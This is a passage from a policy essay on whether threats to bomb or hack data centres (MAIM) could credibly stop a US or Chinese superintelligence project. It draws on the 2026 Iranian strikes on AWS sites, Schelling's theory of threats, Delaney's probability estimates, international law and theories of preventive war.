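Even if both governments agreed on where the red line lay, and each could see when the other had crossed it, MAIM's threat would be believable only if a strike would stop the project. A government that expected to resume work within weeks would have little reason to hold back, even if it were certain of being attacked.

### What an attack can destroy

Missiles can destroy a data centre's buildings, its power and cooling equipment, and its chips, which are usually the most expensive part. The model's weights are much harder to destroy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Developers also save copies of an unfinished model throughout a training run, so that they don't have to start again whenever chips fail, which happens often. If they keep a copy somewhere else, an attack loses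 them the work done since the last save and the time it takes to find other chips. MIRI similarly points out that if hackers spoil a training run, the engineers may not notice at once but can go back to the last good version.

The methods would survive too, because Chinese laboratories have published many of theirs and the researchers who know the rest mostly work in offices far from the data centres. The project would also keep any other sites it had. On Epoch AI's figures, the average site in its database holds only about half of one per cent of the world's AI computing.

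The longer an attacker waits, the less an attack can achieve. Destroying the site before the main training run ends may leave the developer with no model. After that, the developer has the weights and can use them wherever there are enough suitable chips. This is a problem for a threat tied to an intelligence recursion, because a recursion can start only after someone has trained a model that can do research. Bombing data centres would still slow a recursion, since every copy of the model needs chips, but a developer with half its chips left could still run about half as many AI researchers.

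### How long would rebuilding take?

PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026), a note for investors, says the shell of a very large data centre takes roughly 18 to 24 months to build, and that power is increasingly the main constraint. Huawei's Horinger site took a similar time, about 20 months from land clearing to the first working building. Rebuilding on an old site might be quicker if the grid connection survived.

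A damaged site could also be out of action for a long time. Gladstone AI's 2025 report, as TIME described it, claimed that one cheap attack could put a $2 billion data centre offline for six months to a year. Gladstone redacted the details, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Gladstone also expected China to delay deliveries of generators, transformers and other parts if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. Those delays could prolong repairs to an American site without another attack.

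*Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to estimate how long strikes would delay a whole programme, which differs from the delay to one site. It starts from a forecast of each country's computing power, removes some of it, and calculates how much later the country would reach various levels of "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). The model varies the share of computing power destroyed, whether the attacker also hits the supply chain, whether the strikes happen once or continue, and whether the victim then concentrates its remaining chips in its leading project.

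Simple arithmetic shows why these assumptions matter so much. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year. If an attack destroyed a tenth of the stock and deliveries went on as planned, the stock would be back to its original size in about seven weeks. Recovery would take seven months if the attack destroyed half the chips, and only eleven months if it destroyed nine-tenths.

In practice, recovery would probably be slower, because the new chips need buildings and electricity. If the attacker also stopped deliveries, there might be no recovery. But advanced chips depend on companies in several countries, so the attacker would be fighting a much wider war. However, a government could move chips from chatbots to its most important project, so the country might lose half its chips without that project losing any.

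### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

The first real evidence of what happens when a state attacks large data centres comes from Iran's war with the United States and Israel. On 1 March 2026, early in the war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates, and an explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. According to the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators and is cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water from the fire suppression systems did further damage in some places.

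AWS divides each region into at least three zones, each with its own power and cooling. A region can normally survive the loss of one zone. The UAE region lost two of its three zones, and the Bahrain region lost one. Computing, storage and database services failed, which disrupted several large UAE banks, the payments firms Hubpay and Alaan, and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company. The effects were "localized and limited", according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*, unlike those of earlier AWS software faults, which had disrupted services around the world.

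Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military, and had chosen the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. AWS wouldn't discuss that work. The Guards may not have aimed at the site at all. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes the damage there to debris from a drone that had been shot down.

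Further attacks interrupted the repairs. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* ("Iranian drones knocked out Amazon's data centres") reports more drone activity in Bahrain on 24 March and a fire at a site linked to AWS about a week later. At the end of April, Amazon still expected the work to take several more months. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz had made it slower and more expensive to bring in heavy equipment. An internal AWS document described in the article listed 14 racks of servers as out of service and five more as affected at a Dubai site that took a direct hit. That is few for a large data centre, so many of the computers may have survived, but the building was damaged, water had got in and the cooling had failed.

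On 21 July, after fighting resumed, the Revolutionary Guards announced that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. They called this retaliation for an American strike on Darkhovin, an unfinished Iranian nuclear power station. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence for the claim. Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline for months, so the outage didn't confirm that missiles had hit it.

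In mid-September Amazon announced that it could not restore anything held only in one of the three UAE zones. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, adds that damage to several zones had taken the whole Bahrain region offline. By then most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they had managed to copy. Careem had moved its services overnight and declared them fully restored the next day.

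Amazon was still working on replacements in late October. It could no longer recover data that customers had not moved out of Bahrain in time, and said it would next give an update on that region in early 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). In November the Slovenian newspaper Delo described some customers' data as permanently lost in *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih* ("Data centres are a new target in military conflicts"), which also mentions attacks on computing centres in Russia and Ukraine. Late that month, Tiền Phong's *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran*, a Vietnamese article about the Gulf's technology ambitions, reported that Iran was warning of more attacks on the Gulf's digital infrastructure if fighting resumed.

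### Cloud sites and AI projects

The damage has lasted about as long as Gladstone's estimate would suggest, and some of it has lasted longer than Amazon first expected. This is only weak evidence that strikes would work against a superintelligence project, because Iran was already at war and was hitting cloud facilities in two small states, not trying to halt AI research.

Amazon had less reason to hurry repairs than a government racing for superintelligence would. It had 39 regions worldwide and could serve many Gulf customers from elsewhere, so it had little to gain by rushing engineers and expensive equipment into a war zone. The United States or China would probably spend whatever it took, and could draw on many more sites at home. Iran also attacked Bahrain repeatedly, so the slow repairs there are better evidence about a long campaign than about a single strike.

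An AI developer would find it harder to move its work than Careem did. A ride-hailing company can rent ordinary servers almost anywhere, but few places have enough connected AI chips to spare for a frontier training run. Losing a training site could therefore hurt a developer much more than losing a zone hurt Amazon's customers, at least until the developer reassigned chips from other work to training.

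The Gulf also provides some evidence about the effect of threats. In April Iran threatened to annihilate Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi whose backers include OpenAI and Nvidia, but it has not carried out the threat. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned the region's governments and investors to give "no finance, equity, land, and energy" to AI companies that helped Iran's enemies. EnterpriseAM reports that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf has continued without broad stoppages, and that Stargate's builders expected to deliver their first 200 megawatts by the end of the year. But insurance costs rose sharply, and an industry consultant said some developers' boards had become more cautious about further investment.

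Iran's threats were believable, but construction went on. This suggests that threats alone may not stop companies from building AI infrastructure. The comparison is loose, though, because Iran was demanding that companies stop helping its enemies, which they could in principle have done while continuing to build.

### Delay without denial

MIRI mainly objects to the threat because sabotage will probably only delay a project. A cyberweapon designed to wreck chips would have to work on many kinds of hardware run by different organisations, and operators who noticed the attack could switch off the remaining hardware to protect it. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. Missiles and drones would also struggle to reach enough of the hardware.

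MIRI's essay also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. In these games, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotage each other's projects in secret, and both continue developing AI, but more slowly than they otherwise would. The essay's author had yet to see a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. The author admits that the sample is small, and the results also depend on how much damage the organisers and players assume sabotage does, so they can't settle the question.

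Wildeford and Delaney are less certain that attacks would fail. When they compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, they mark MAIM's red lines as a clear failure but put a question mark against whether its attacks would succeed. A country could rebuild its data centres or move training to other facilities, and its researchers don't need any particular building to keep improving algorithms. Nobody has tried attacking a frontier project in this way. Wildeford and Delaney argue that this uncertainty could deter the attacker, since a government is less likely to risk a war for an attack that may not work.

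If each strike only delays the programme, the attacker has to strike again whenever the victim has rebuilt enough to continue. Repairs take between six months and two years, so the attacks could continue for as long as the rivalry lasts. After the first strike, the victim would expect more and improve its defences. The attacker would also have to find the new sites, which the victim would have good reason to hide.

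MIRI doubts that the prospect of delay would deter a state that expected its project to let it dominate the world. The attacker would have to threaten something worse, such as strikes on targets unrelated to AI, and MAIM would then become deterrence by punishment, with a higher risk of escalation. The essay also offers a counterargument based on leaders often being risk-averse. They might abandon a project if they were nearly certain to lose an enormous investment, even if the possible prize seemed to justify the gamble. This seems most plausible for a project that depends on private investors. A government that thought its survival was at stake would be harder to discourage.

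### What a few months could buy

Defenders of MAIM can reply that an attack doesn't have to stop a project permanently. The defender who answered Wildeford and Delaney argued that the danger lies in the gap between the United States and China. If so, the attacker only needs to close the gap or keep it small. By Wildeford and Delaney's estimate of China's lag in 2025, delaying the leading American projects by six months to a year would have let China catch up or move ahead.

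Delay could matter even more during recursive self-improvement, when six months of research might produce as much progress as years at the old pace. But a strike would have to stop the whole process to cause that much delay. Destroying a tenth of the chips would slow it only slightly, and the leader might replace them within weeks.

This reply has merit, but a few months are useful only if someone uses them well, for instance to negotiate an agreement between the two governments or to let the weaker one catch up. Robert Johnson expected a raid on China's nuclear sites in 1964 to gain four or five years, and the United States still decided against it. An attacker that overtook its rival would also give the rival the same reason to attack.

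Defenders of strike threats also argue that frontier AI still depends on a "vast centralization of compute", and that states have the military means to cripple any project that needs it. This is largely right for training, and the sites are getting bigger. *Data Center Warfare* lists planned American campuses of between 7 and 11 gigawatts, while the largest site in Epoch AI's database draws about one gigawatt. It warns that such campuses concentrate enormous economic and military value in "a handful of fixed sites".

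If companies build these campuses and use them for training, a Chinese threat to stop an American project will become more credible. The threat is less credible once training is over, because a developer can spread thousands of AI researchers across many data centres more easily than one training run.

### Dispersal and hardening

A state that expects an attack can make its AI projects harder to destroy by spreading each project's chips across several sites. If the chips are divided equally among ten sites, a successful strike on one would destroy a tenth of them rather than all of them. Decentralised training methods, such as the DeepMind one that Clark described, make it more practical to spread a single training run across sites, although slow connections between them still make the work less efficient.

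*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026), a response to the March attacks, urges governments to spread data centres out and treat them as critical infrastructure. According to EnterpriseAM, the UAE is considering building a planned 5-gigawatt campus as a network of sites across the country, instead of putting it all on 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. The plan isn't final, and it would probably leave Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase, where it is. Governments can't easily spread out data centres they have already built, so the advice is mainly useful for new ones.

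Distance also protects less than it used to. War on the Rocks cites Ukraine's strikes on Moscow and Iran's on the Gulf to argue that no data centre can now rely on distance alone. A dispersed project would be hard to destroy mainly because the attacker would have to find and hit so many places.

Most data centres have guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders. Cheaper defences against drones include nets and jamming equipment, while expensive ones include air defence systems and underground construction. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering underground sites. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and geopolitics at the Carnegie Endowment, told EnterpriseAM that there are many ways to harden a data centre "but it's expensive". A company won't want to pay for a bunker if its competitors don't. A government might pay, but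 Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that the largest sites would be very difficult to bury. Nets would do nothing against a great power's missiles.

The defender who answered Wildeford and Delaney accepts that dispersal and hardening would weaken MAIM, and says states should therefore keep their projects vulnerable. States might agree to keep their chips centralised, reveal where the chips are and what they are used for, and leave the buildings unhardened. Wildeford and Delaney list a similar step among those the United States could take to uphold MAIM: "even making AI intentionally vulnerable to attack".

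It is hard to imagine an American president defending that policy after a Chinese strike, or a Chinese leader agreeing to it while the United States had the larger AI industry. The UAE, which has lost data centres to an attack, is considering the opposite, and Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient too. If the large powers do the same, threats to stop their projects by force will become less credible. But dispersal would take years, and a rival that relied on being able to strike would be under the most pressure to act before the new sites opened.

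## Would a large power risk the retaliation?

A strike that destroyed every data centre in America or China would leave that country's nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers untouched. The country could then kill millions of the attacker's people. So if either government threatens to bomb the other's AI projects, it has to persuade its rival that it would rather run this risk than let the rival finish a piece of software, which would be quite an odd preference.

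### Schelling's problem

The economist Thomas Schelling studied threats that would hurt whoever carried them out. During the Cold War, the United States promised to defend West Germany, with nuclear weapons if necessary. But if the Soviets had invaded, keeping that promise could have led to the destruction of American cities. The Soviets could see this, and might have concluded that an American president would break his word.

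Schelling thought a government could make such threats more believable by making it hard to back down, either by staking its reputation in public or by putting its soldiers in the way. The American garrison in West Berlin was far too small to stop the Soviet army, but no president could easily have ignored its destruction. A government could also threaten to run a risk, which Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who would never deliberately start a nuclear war might still do things that made one slightly more likely, and carry on until the other side gave way.

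MAIM has an advantage here, because a state that carries out its threat gets rid of a dangerous project, but it may then face retaliation. Suppose China falls behind and bombs American data centres. The American president now has Schelling's problem too, because a nuclear reply would bring Chinese missiles down on American cities and wouldn't restore the data centres. If Chinese leaders expected him to do nothing, their threat would be quite believable. But he would have plenty of options short of nuclear war, such as bombing Chinese data centres or naval bases, and China would then have to decide how to respond. Each reply might look reasonable to the government that ordered it, yet nobody could say beforehand where the exchange would end. A threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is therefore a threat to run some risk of nuclear war, and both sides would have to guess how large that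 risk was.

Countries have sometimes bombed nuclear powers without starting a nuclear war. In May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles, aircraft and drones for four days, hitting targets including air bases, and then stopped. Iran has repeatedly fired missiles at Israel, which almost certainly has nuclear weapons. But India said at the outset that it was hitting militant camps and had avoided Pakistan's army, which made it easier for both governments to stop. An attack on a country's leading AI projects would target something its government considered vital, and since the victim could rebuild, the attacker might have to strike again.

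Schelling also distinguished between deterring someone from starting something and compelling them to stop. Compelling them is usually harder because they have to give way in public. A threat to attack if the United States begins an intelligence recursion is still deterrence, but a demand that American companies shut down projects on which they have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars would be compulsion. I doubt any president could be seen to obey such a demand.

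### How China's commentators responded

The Chinese reactions to the CNAS report were mostly about retaliation. In a commentary, Global Times called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It said that both countries are nuclear powers and that the meaning of a strike on Chinese data centres "needs no elaboration", but it named no targets or weapons.

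Hu Xijin, who edited Global Times until 2021, argued in an article published on the Chinese news site ifeng.com on 4 September 2026 that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. He wanted China to respond first by attacking American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific. If the United States had hit the Chinese mainland, he thought China should also attack targets on American soil. He suggested putting a conventional warhead on an intercontinental missile, which would cost a few hundred million yuan, and said China could well afford it. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads ready for use as soon as possible. The Pentagon predicted in its 2025 report on Chinese military power that China would pass 1,000 by 2030, and Hu hoped it would do so by then or sooner.

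Hu's reasoning is close to Schelling's. He feared that the United States might attack if it judged that China wouldn't strike back in kind, so he wanted to remove any doubt that it would. He insisted that he didn't want a war and that firmness was the best way to avoid one.

The missile is the weakest part of Hu's plan. Oscar Delaney, who wrote the critique of MAIM with Wildeford, works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. He notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China's long-range missiles don't seem to allow it to launch a strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear. An American president who saw one coming would have perhaps half an hour to decide whether to believe it carried ordinary explosives. The United States has had the same problem. In the 2000s Congress refused to pay for conventional warheads on submarine-launched Trident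 missiles, largely because Russia might mistake one for a nuclear attack. The same ambiguity would arise if China struck first to stop an American AI project.

Hu doesn't speak for anyone in government. He described himself as a retired journalist with influence online, writing as a private citizen, and pointed out that neither country's officials discuss such showdowns in public. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, reports that he posted the article on Weibo, a Chinese social network, where censors could have removed it. Their decision to leave it up suggests the authorities didn't much mind Americans reading it, but it doesn't commit them to anything. Hu also has a poor record of predicting Chinese retaliation. In 2022 he wrote that China could shoot down American fighters if they escorted Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, to Taiwan.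 She went, and China held large military exercises instead.

Global Times is closer to the state, since it belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper, but its commentaries aren't government policy either. The Foreign Ministry does not appear to have responded to the CNAS report. On 9 September its spokeswoman Mao Ning was asked about a different AI dispute, an American accusation that six Chinese companies had systematically copied the abilities of American models. She asked the Americans to stop making groundless accusations and said the two countries should co-operate more on AI, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM*. About a week later the defence minister, Dong Jun, told a forum in Beijing that countries needed more security dialogue about AI, according to City News Service's *Daily Buzz* (2026).

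These mild official statements shouldn't reassure American planners much. If the United States bombed Inner Mongolia, Chinese leaders would face enormous pressure to respond, and Hu's article gives some idea of the demands they would hear. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, so it would most likely respond with conventional attacks on the American bases and ships within easy reach.

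### Delaney's three claims

Delaney breaks the MAIM argument into three claims and puts a probability on each. He assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead and China would be the attacker.

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He gives this about 70 per cent.
- If so, China will attack American AI development in some way. He gives this about 60 per cent.
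- If China does both, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He gives this about 60 per cent as well.

Delaney counts China as losing nearly all its power if either the Communist Party falls or the country stops being a great power. Automated research could turn a small American lead into a very large one, and he expects Chinese intelligence to notice. But he observes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. Even an early superintelligence might struggle to disable a nuclear arsenal, because a state can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks. If even a few dozen Chinese warheads survived, the United States could not safely dictate terms.

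This last point is a problem for MAIM. If Chinese leaders trust their nuclear weapons to protect them from an American superintelligence, they have little reason to attack. If they don't, they have a strong reason to attack early, while those weapons still deter the United States. The credibility of a Chinese threat therefore depends more on whether they trust those weapons than on almost anything they could say in public.

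On the second claim, Delaney thinks China would find it very hard to trust an American promise not to abuse a decisive lead, because nothing could hold the United States to it afterwards. He considers a remedy in which the United States would build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor without the same rule, but he suspects the United States wouldn't want to accept such a strict limit. Chinese leaders would also have reasons not to strike. They would fear escalation, might hope to catch up, and would have to do something far outside normal peacetime behaviour, though a war over Taiwan would remove much of that last obstacle.

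The third claim rests on American caution. Most Americans don't especially want world domination, and many would accept a future in which both countries survived as great powers. Delaney also expects that a China frightened enough to attack would agree to limit its own AI, which would make a settlement easier. But American politicians might see giving way as weakness, or might not take China's warnings seriously, since many of its past "final warnings" came to little.

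Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. His own definitions suggest that this chance is 42 per cent (70 per cent of 60 per cent), because he counts the second claim as true only if Chinese attacks delay American AI by six months or more. The 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also backs down afterwards. That leaves about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down.

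These numbers are not very reliable, because they are one analyst's judgements about events with no precedent. Delaney's list of methods runs from cyberattacks through missile strikes to nuclear weapons, and he thinks China is much less likely to use the harsher ones, so most of the 42 per cent presumably comes from hacking and quiet sabotage. The method also has trouble with a threat that succeeds completely. If the Americans held back because they believed China, there would be no attack, and the second claim would strictly be false.

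### Would the target give way?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) published one of the first detailed criticisms of MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary that appeared within days of the original paper. They called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and worried that states would attack too early on bad information. They also doubted that even a believable threat would work. A state would lose its AI programme whether it gave the programme up or ignored the threat and was attacked, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid an attack.

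Invented numbers illustrate how strong this point is. Suppose a government values dominance at 100 and thinks its rival has an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. Carrying on is then worth 20, and giving up is worth 0. If a successful attack also does 10 units of other damage, carrying on is still worth 12. The other damage has to exceed 25 before giving up looks better. So a rival that can usually, but not always, stop a project has to threaten considerable other damage too, and the more damage it threatens, the more dangerous the threat is to carry out.

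Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Threats would force the state to spend money on hardening its data centres, leaving less for research. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least learn how determined it was. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest aiming the harshest threats at the riskiest kinds of research, above all a recursion. This suggestion weakens the RAND objection, because a company that avoids a recursion keeps its chips, its customers and most of its research, and would lose much more if someone bombed it. But the suggestion works only if the rival can tell a recursion from ordinary research and the company believes that obeying will keep it safe.

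Two of the RAND authors have since moved further from threats of force. Frelinger and Mueller want AI systems that can withstand an attack, and Michael Mazarr argues for mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

### How much would a frightened state risk?

Hendrycks and Khoja mainly answer doubts about escalation by arguing that a state facing permanent subjection would accept dangers it would normally refuse. Such a state would see its rival's project as an imminent threat to its existence, and no promise of peaceful use would reassure it. On this view, a state that sabotages a rival's bid for total dominance is defending itself against an aggressor.

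There is some historical precedent for taking such a risk. In 1941, after the United States cut off most of its oil, Japan chose to attack a country with a far larger economy. Several Japanese leaders doubted that Japan could win a long war, but they thought the embargo would slowly cripple the country and preferred to take the risk.

The Soviet Union behaved differently in the 1980s, in a case that resembles superintelligence more closely. In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, called it an attempt to disarm his country, and a working shield might have done that. The Soviets complained, studied cheap ways to defeat the shield, and tried to negotiate it away, but they didn't attack American laboratories. Many Soviet scientists thought the shield would never work, which must have made restraint easier,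 but plenty of scientists say similar things about superintelligence today.

A leader who thought subjection and nuclear war equally bad would strike only if the strike lowered the chance of subjection by more than it raised the chance of nuclear war. Most leaders would probably think nuclear war worse, since it could kill them and much of their population. A strike might cause a delay of a year or so, which would lower the long-run chance of subjection only somewhat. The argument from survival makes the threat more believable, but only when the leaders making it are already convinced that superintelligence is close, that it will bring dominance and that a strike would prevent it. A leader who doubts any of these has a good excuse to wait.

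### Hacking is easier to believe than bombing

Hacking and covert sabotage carry much less risk, because the attacker can deny them and the victim can choose not to protest. American and Chinese officials already regularly accuse each other of such attacks. In August 2026 the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into China's National Time Service Center and preparing to disrupt it, according to Global Times' *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks*. An unnamed cybersecurity expert in the same article claimed that one American hacking group had stolen emails from a single organisation for nearly a year and was particularly interested in AI work in China's aerospace sector. In March of that year, a ministry spokeswoman was asked about reports that the Pentagon wanted AI tools to search for weaknesses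 in China's power grids. She called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026).

These claims come from one side and are hard to check, but China reportedly responded to them by protesting. The United States has responded to Chinese hacking by protesting, filing criminal charges and seizing web domains. So either government could plausibly spoil a training run without starting a war.

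Wildeford and Delaney are more concerned about retaliation. They point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might risk nuclear war even by hacking. This warning is reasonable for an attack that blacked out several states to reach the data centres connected to the grid, but it seems far-fetched for one that ruined a single company's model.

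Secrecy makes hacking less risky, but it also makes hacking a poor threat. China can parade its missiles through Beijing without making them less effective. But if it told an American company exactly how it could corrupt a training run, the engineers would fix the fault. A vague claim gives less away but is easier to dismiss as bluster. So outsiders can readily believe that a state would hack its rival, but they find it hard to judge whether it could do enough damage to matter.

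A government can try to get round this by hinting in private and denying everything in public. An American newspaper reported in April 2025 that, at a meeting the previous December, Chinese officials had indicated that China was behind cyberattacks on American infrastructure and that American military support for Taiwan was the reason. China officially called the story "complete disinformation" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report* (2025)). If the story is true, China wanted American officials to know what it could do without admitting it publicly. A similar hint about AI could reach a president, but it would be less likely to influence the companies that make the decisions unless the president passed it on.

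Delaney thinks a state could solve much of this by escalating gradually, starting with minor hacking and moving on to worse sabotage. It could show its seriousness at each step without going straight from threats to missile strikes. This is Schelling's approach of raising the risk bit by bit, and it's probably the most believable form of MAIM. But each step warns the victim to improve its defences before the next. The steps that a large power would readily take are also the ones most likely to cause only a short delay.

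### Who is threatening whom?

An American threat against China has more military force behind it than a Chinese threat against the United States. The United States has many more nuclear warheads than China and far more practice at bombing distant countries. But it has less reason to attack than China does as long as American companies lead in AI. It would also be attacking the mainland of a nuclear power, in some cases in the northern and western regions where China keeps missile silos, so China might think the real target was its nuclear force. As that force grows, American threats will become harder to believe.

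China has a stronger motive, because it has fewer chips and would be the one left behind, but it is less able to strike. It has no bases near the continental United States, and its long-range missiles raise the problem Delaney describes. Chinese threats of hacking are therefore quite believable, but threats of bombing are believable mainly if the two countries are already at war.

Russia has roughly as many nuclear weapons as the United States but very little frontier AI, so it can't hope to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a state might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models, and Delaney also thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China. But the war in Ukraine has made Russian threats less credible. Since 2022 Russia has repeatedly warned of grave consequences if Western countries sent Ukraine better weapons.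 Those countries gradually sent the weapons anyway, and Russia didn't attack NATO.

A large power can threaten a small one much more convincingly, as the strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran showed. This matters little for now, because no small country has an AI project that could plausibly dominate the world. The relevant small countries are those that host other people's data centres.

Threats to attack American data centres abroad are probably the most believable kinetic threats. Iran has already carried out some such attacks, and Hu listed American data centres in the Asia-Pacific among his first targets. An attacker would avoid American soil and might hope that the United States wouldn't risk a nuclear war over buildings abroad. The risk to the attacker would depend on the host country. Japan, South Korea and Australia have defence treaties with the United States, while Malaysia and the United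 Arab Emirates have no such guarantee. But an attack abroad would not stop a project whose main sites were in Indiana or Tennessee. The United States would seldom need to bomb a data centre in a third country to stop Chinese work on rented American chips, because it could order the American suppliers to cut the customer off.

### Would the law stop anyone?

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, except with the Security Council's permission or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The United States and China can each veto a Council resolution, so an attacker would have to claim self-defence.

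Lawyers who accept a right to strike first in self-defence usually start with the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A project that might produce superintelligence next year falls far short of that standard. Some British and American government lawyers have argued for a looser test, based on whether the defender will get another chance to act. That test suits Hendrycks and Khoja better, since a recursion might be the last chance. But it still requires an expected armed attack, and training a model isn't one. When they say that a bid for dominance could be considered an act of war, they are predicting how states will come to see it. They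 think norms will change once governments understand the danger, just as states came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Separate rules protect civilian objects once fighting has begun. An attacker may hit a building only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction brings a definite military advantage, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive. The United States defines military contribution more broadly than most countries and includes things that sustain an enemy's war effort. A data centre that serves only banks and hospitals would be off limits, but many large ones also do military work, and a government lawyer could probably make a legal case for bombing them. The law on hacking is less settled, because many experts don't think that data counts as an "object". If they are right, these rules might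 not protect a model's weights at all.

Past cases give little reason to expect that legal doubts alone would stop a frightened government. The United States invaded Iraq without UN Security Council approval and has twice bombed Iran. Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of international condemnation affected decisions to attack nuclear programmes.

The law could matter more to countries whose help the attacker needs. France and Spain refused to let American bombers cross their territory to attack Libya in 1986, and Turkey's parliament kept American ground troops out in 2003. An American air campaign against China would probably depend on bases in Japan, and the United States has agreed to consult Japan before launching combat operations from them. A Japanese prime minister who wanted to refuse could cite the Charter, though the risk of Chinese missiles hitting those bases would probably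 matter more.

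## Does poor intelligence make an attack more likely or less?

A government willing to risk retaliation would still have to judge whether its rival's project was dangerous enough to attack, and its evidence would probably be thin. Thin evidence could hold leaders back, because few want to start a war over misread evidence, or it could lead them to assume the worst. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race to artificial general intelligence") notes that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they can't tell how large or how close the danger is. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how frightened the leaders were before they saw any evidence.

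### Why governments attack rising rivals

War is expensive, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should both prefer to settle. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have the strength and good reason to break it.

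Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If each has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40 from fighting (half of 100, less 10), so both would prefer to split the territory evenly. Now suppose that by next year one of them will have a 90% chance of winning. Its rival could then expect nothing from a war (a tenth of 100, less 10) and would have to accept a settlement worth 20 at most. By fighting now, the rival can expect 40. The rising country would promise to leave it 45, but nothing would make it keep that promise next year. So the rival attacks, although both countries would have been better off if the promise had been kept.

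Neither country in this example has misread the other. A commitment problem can cause a preventive war even when intelligence is perfect. Delaney raises a problem of this kind, worrying that nothing could hold the United States to a promise not to abuse superintelligence.

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro extended the argument to include uncertainty. They pointed out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, such as a nuclear programme, that a government chooses to make and could give up. If a rival can see the investment clearly and would go to war to stop it, the government would face war before it got the weapon, so it doesn't invest. The threat then works without being carried out, as MAIM's proponents hope.

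If a rival can't see clearly what a government is doing, the government may be tempted to build a weapon in secret and reveal it when it's too late for the rival to respond. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence and sometimes hit a country that was building nothing. Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. They also found that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that aren't arming. A state that can attack easily will do so on slight suspicion. Other countries know this and seldom dare to arm, so more of its suspicions will be wrong.

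AI fits their theory only partly. A state can see its rival's data centres but not an intelligence recursion inside them, so rivals are tempted to race in secret. But much of the growth in AI comes from companies selling products, not from a government's decision to invest for military reasons. Giving up that growth would cost far more than cancelling a weapons programme. To that extent AI is closer to Fearon's example, in which power shifts whether or not anyone can see it.

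### When does an attack pay?

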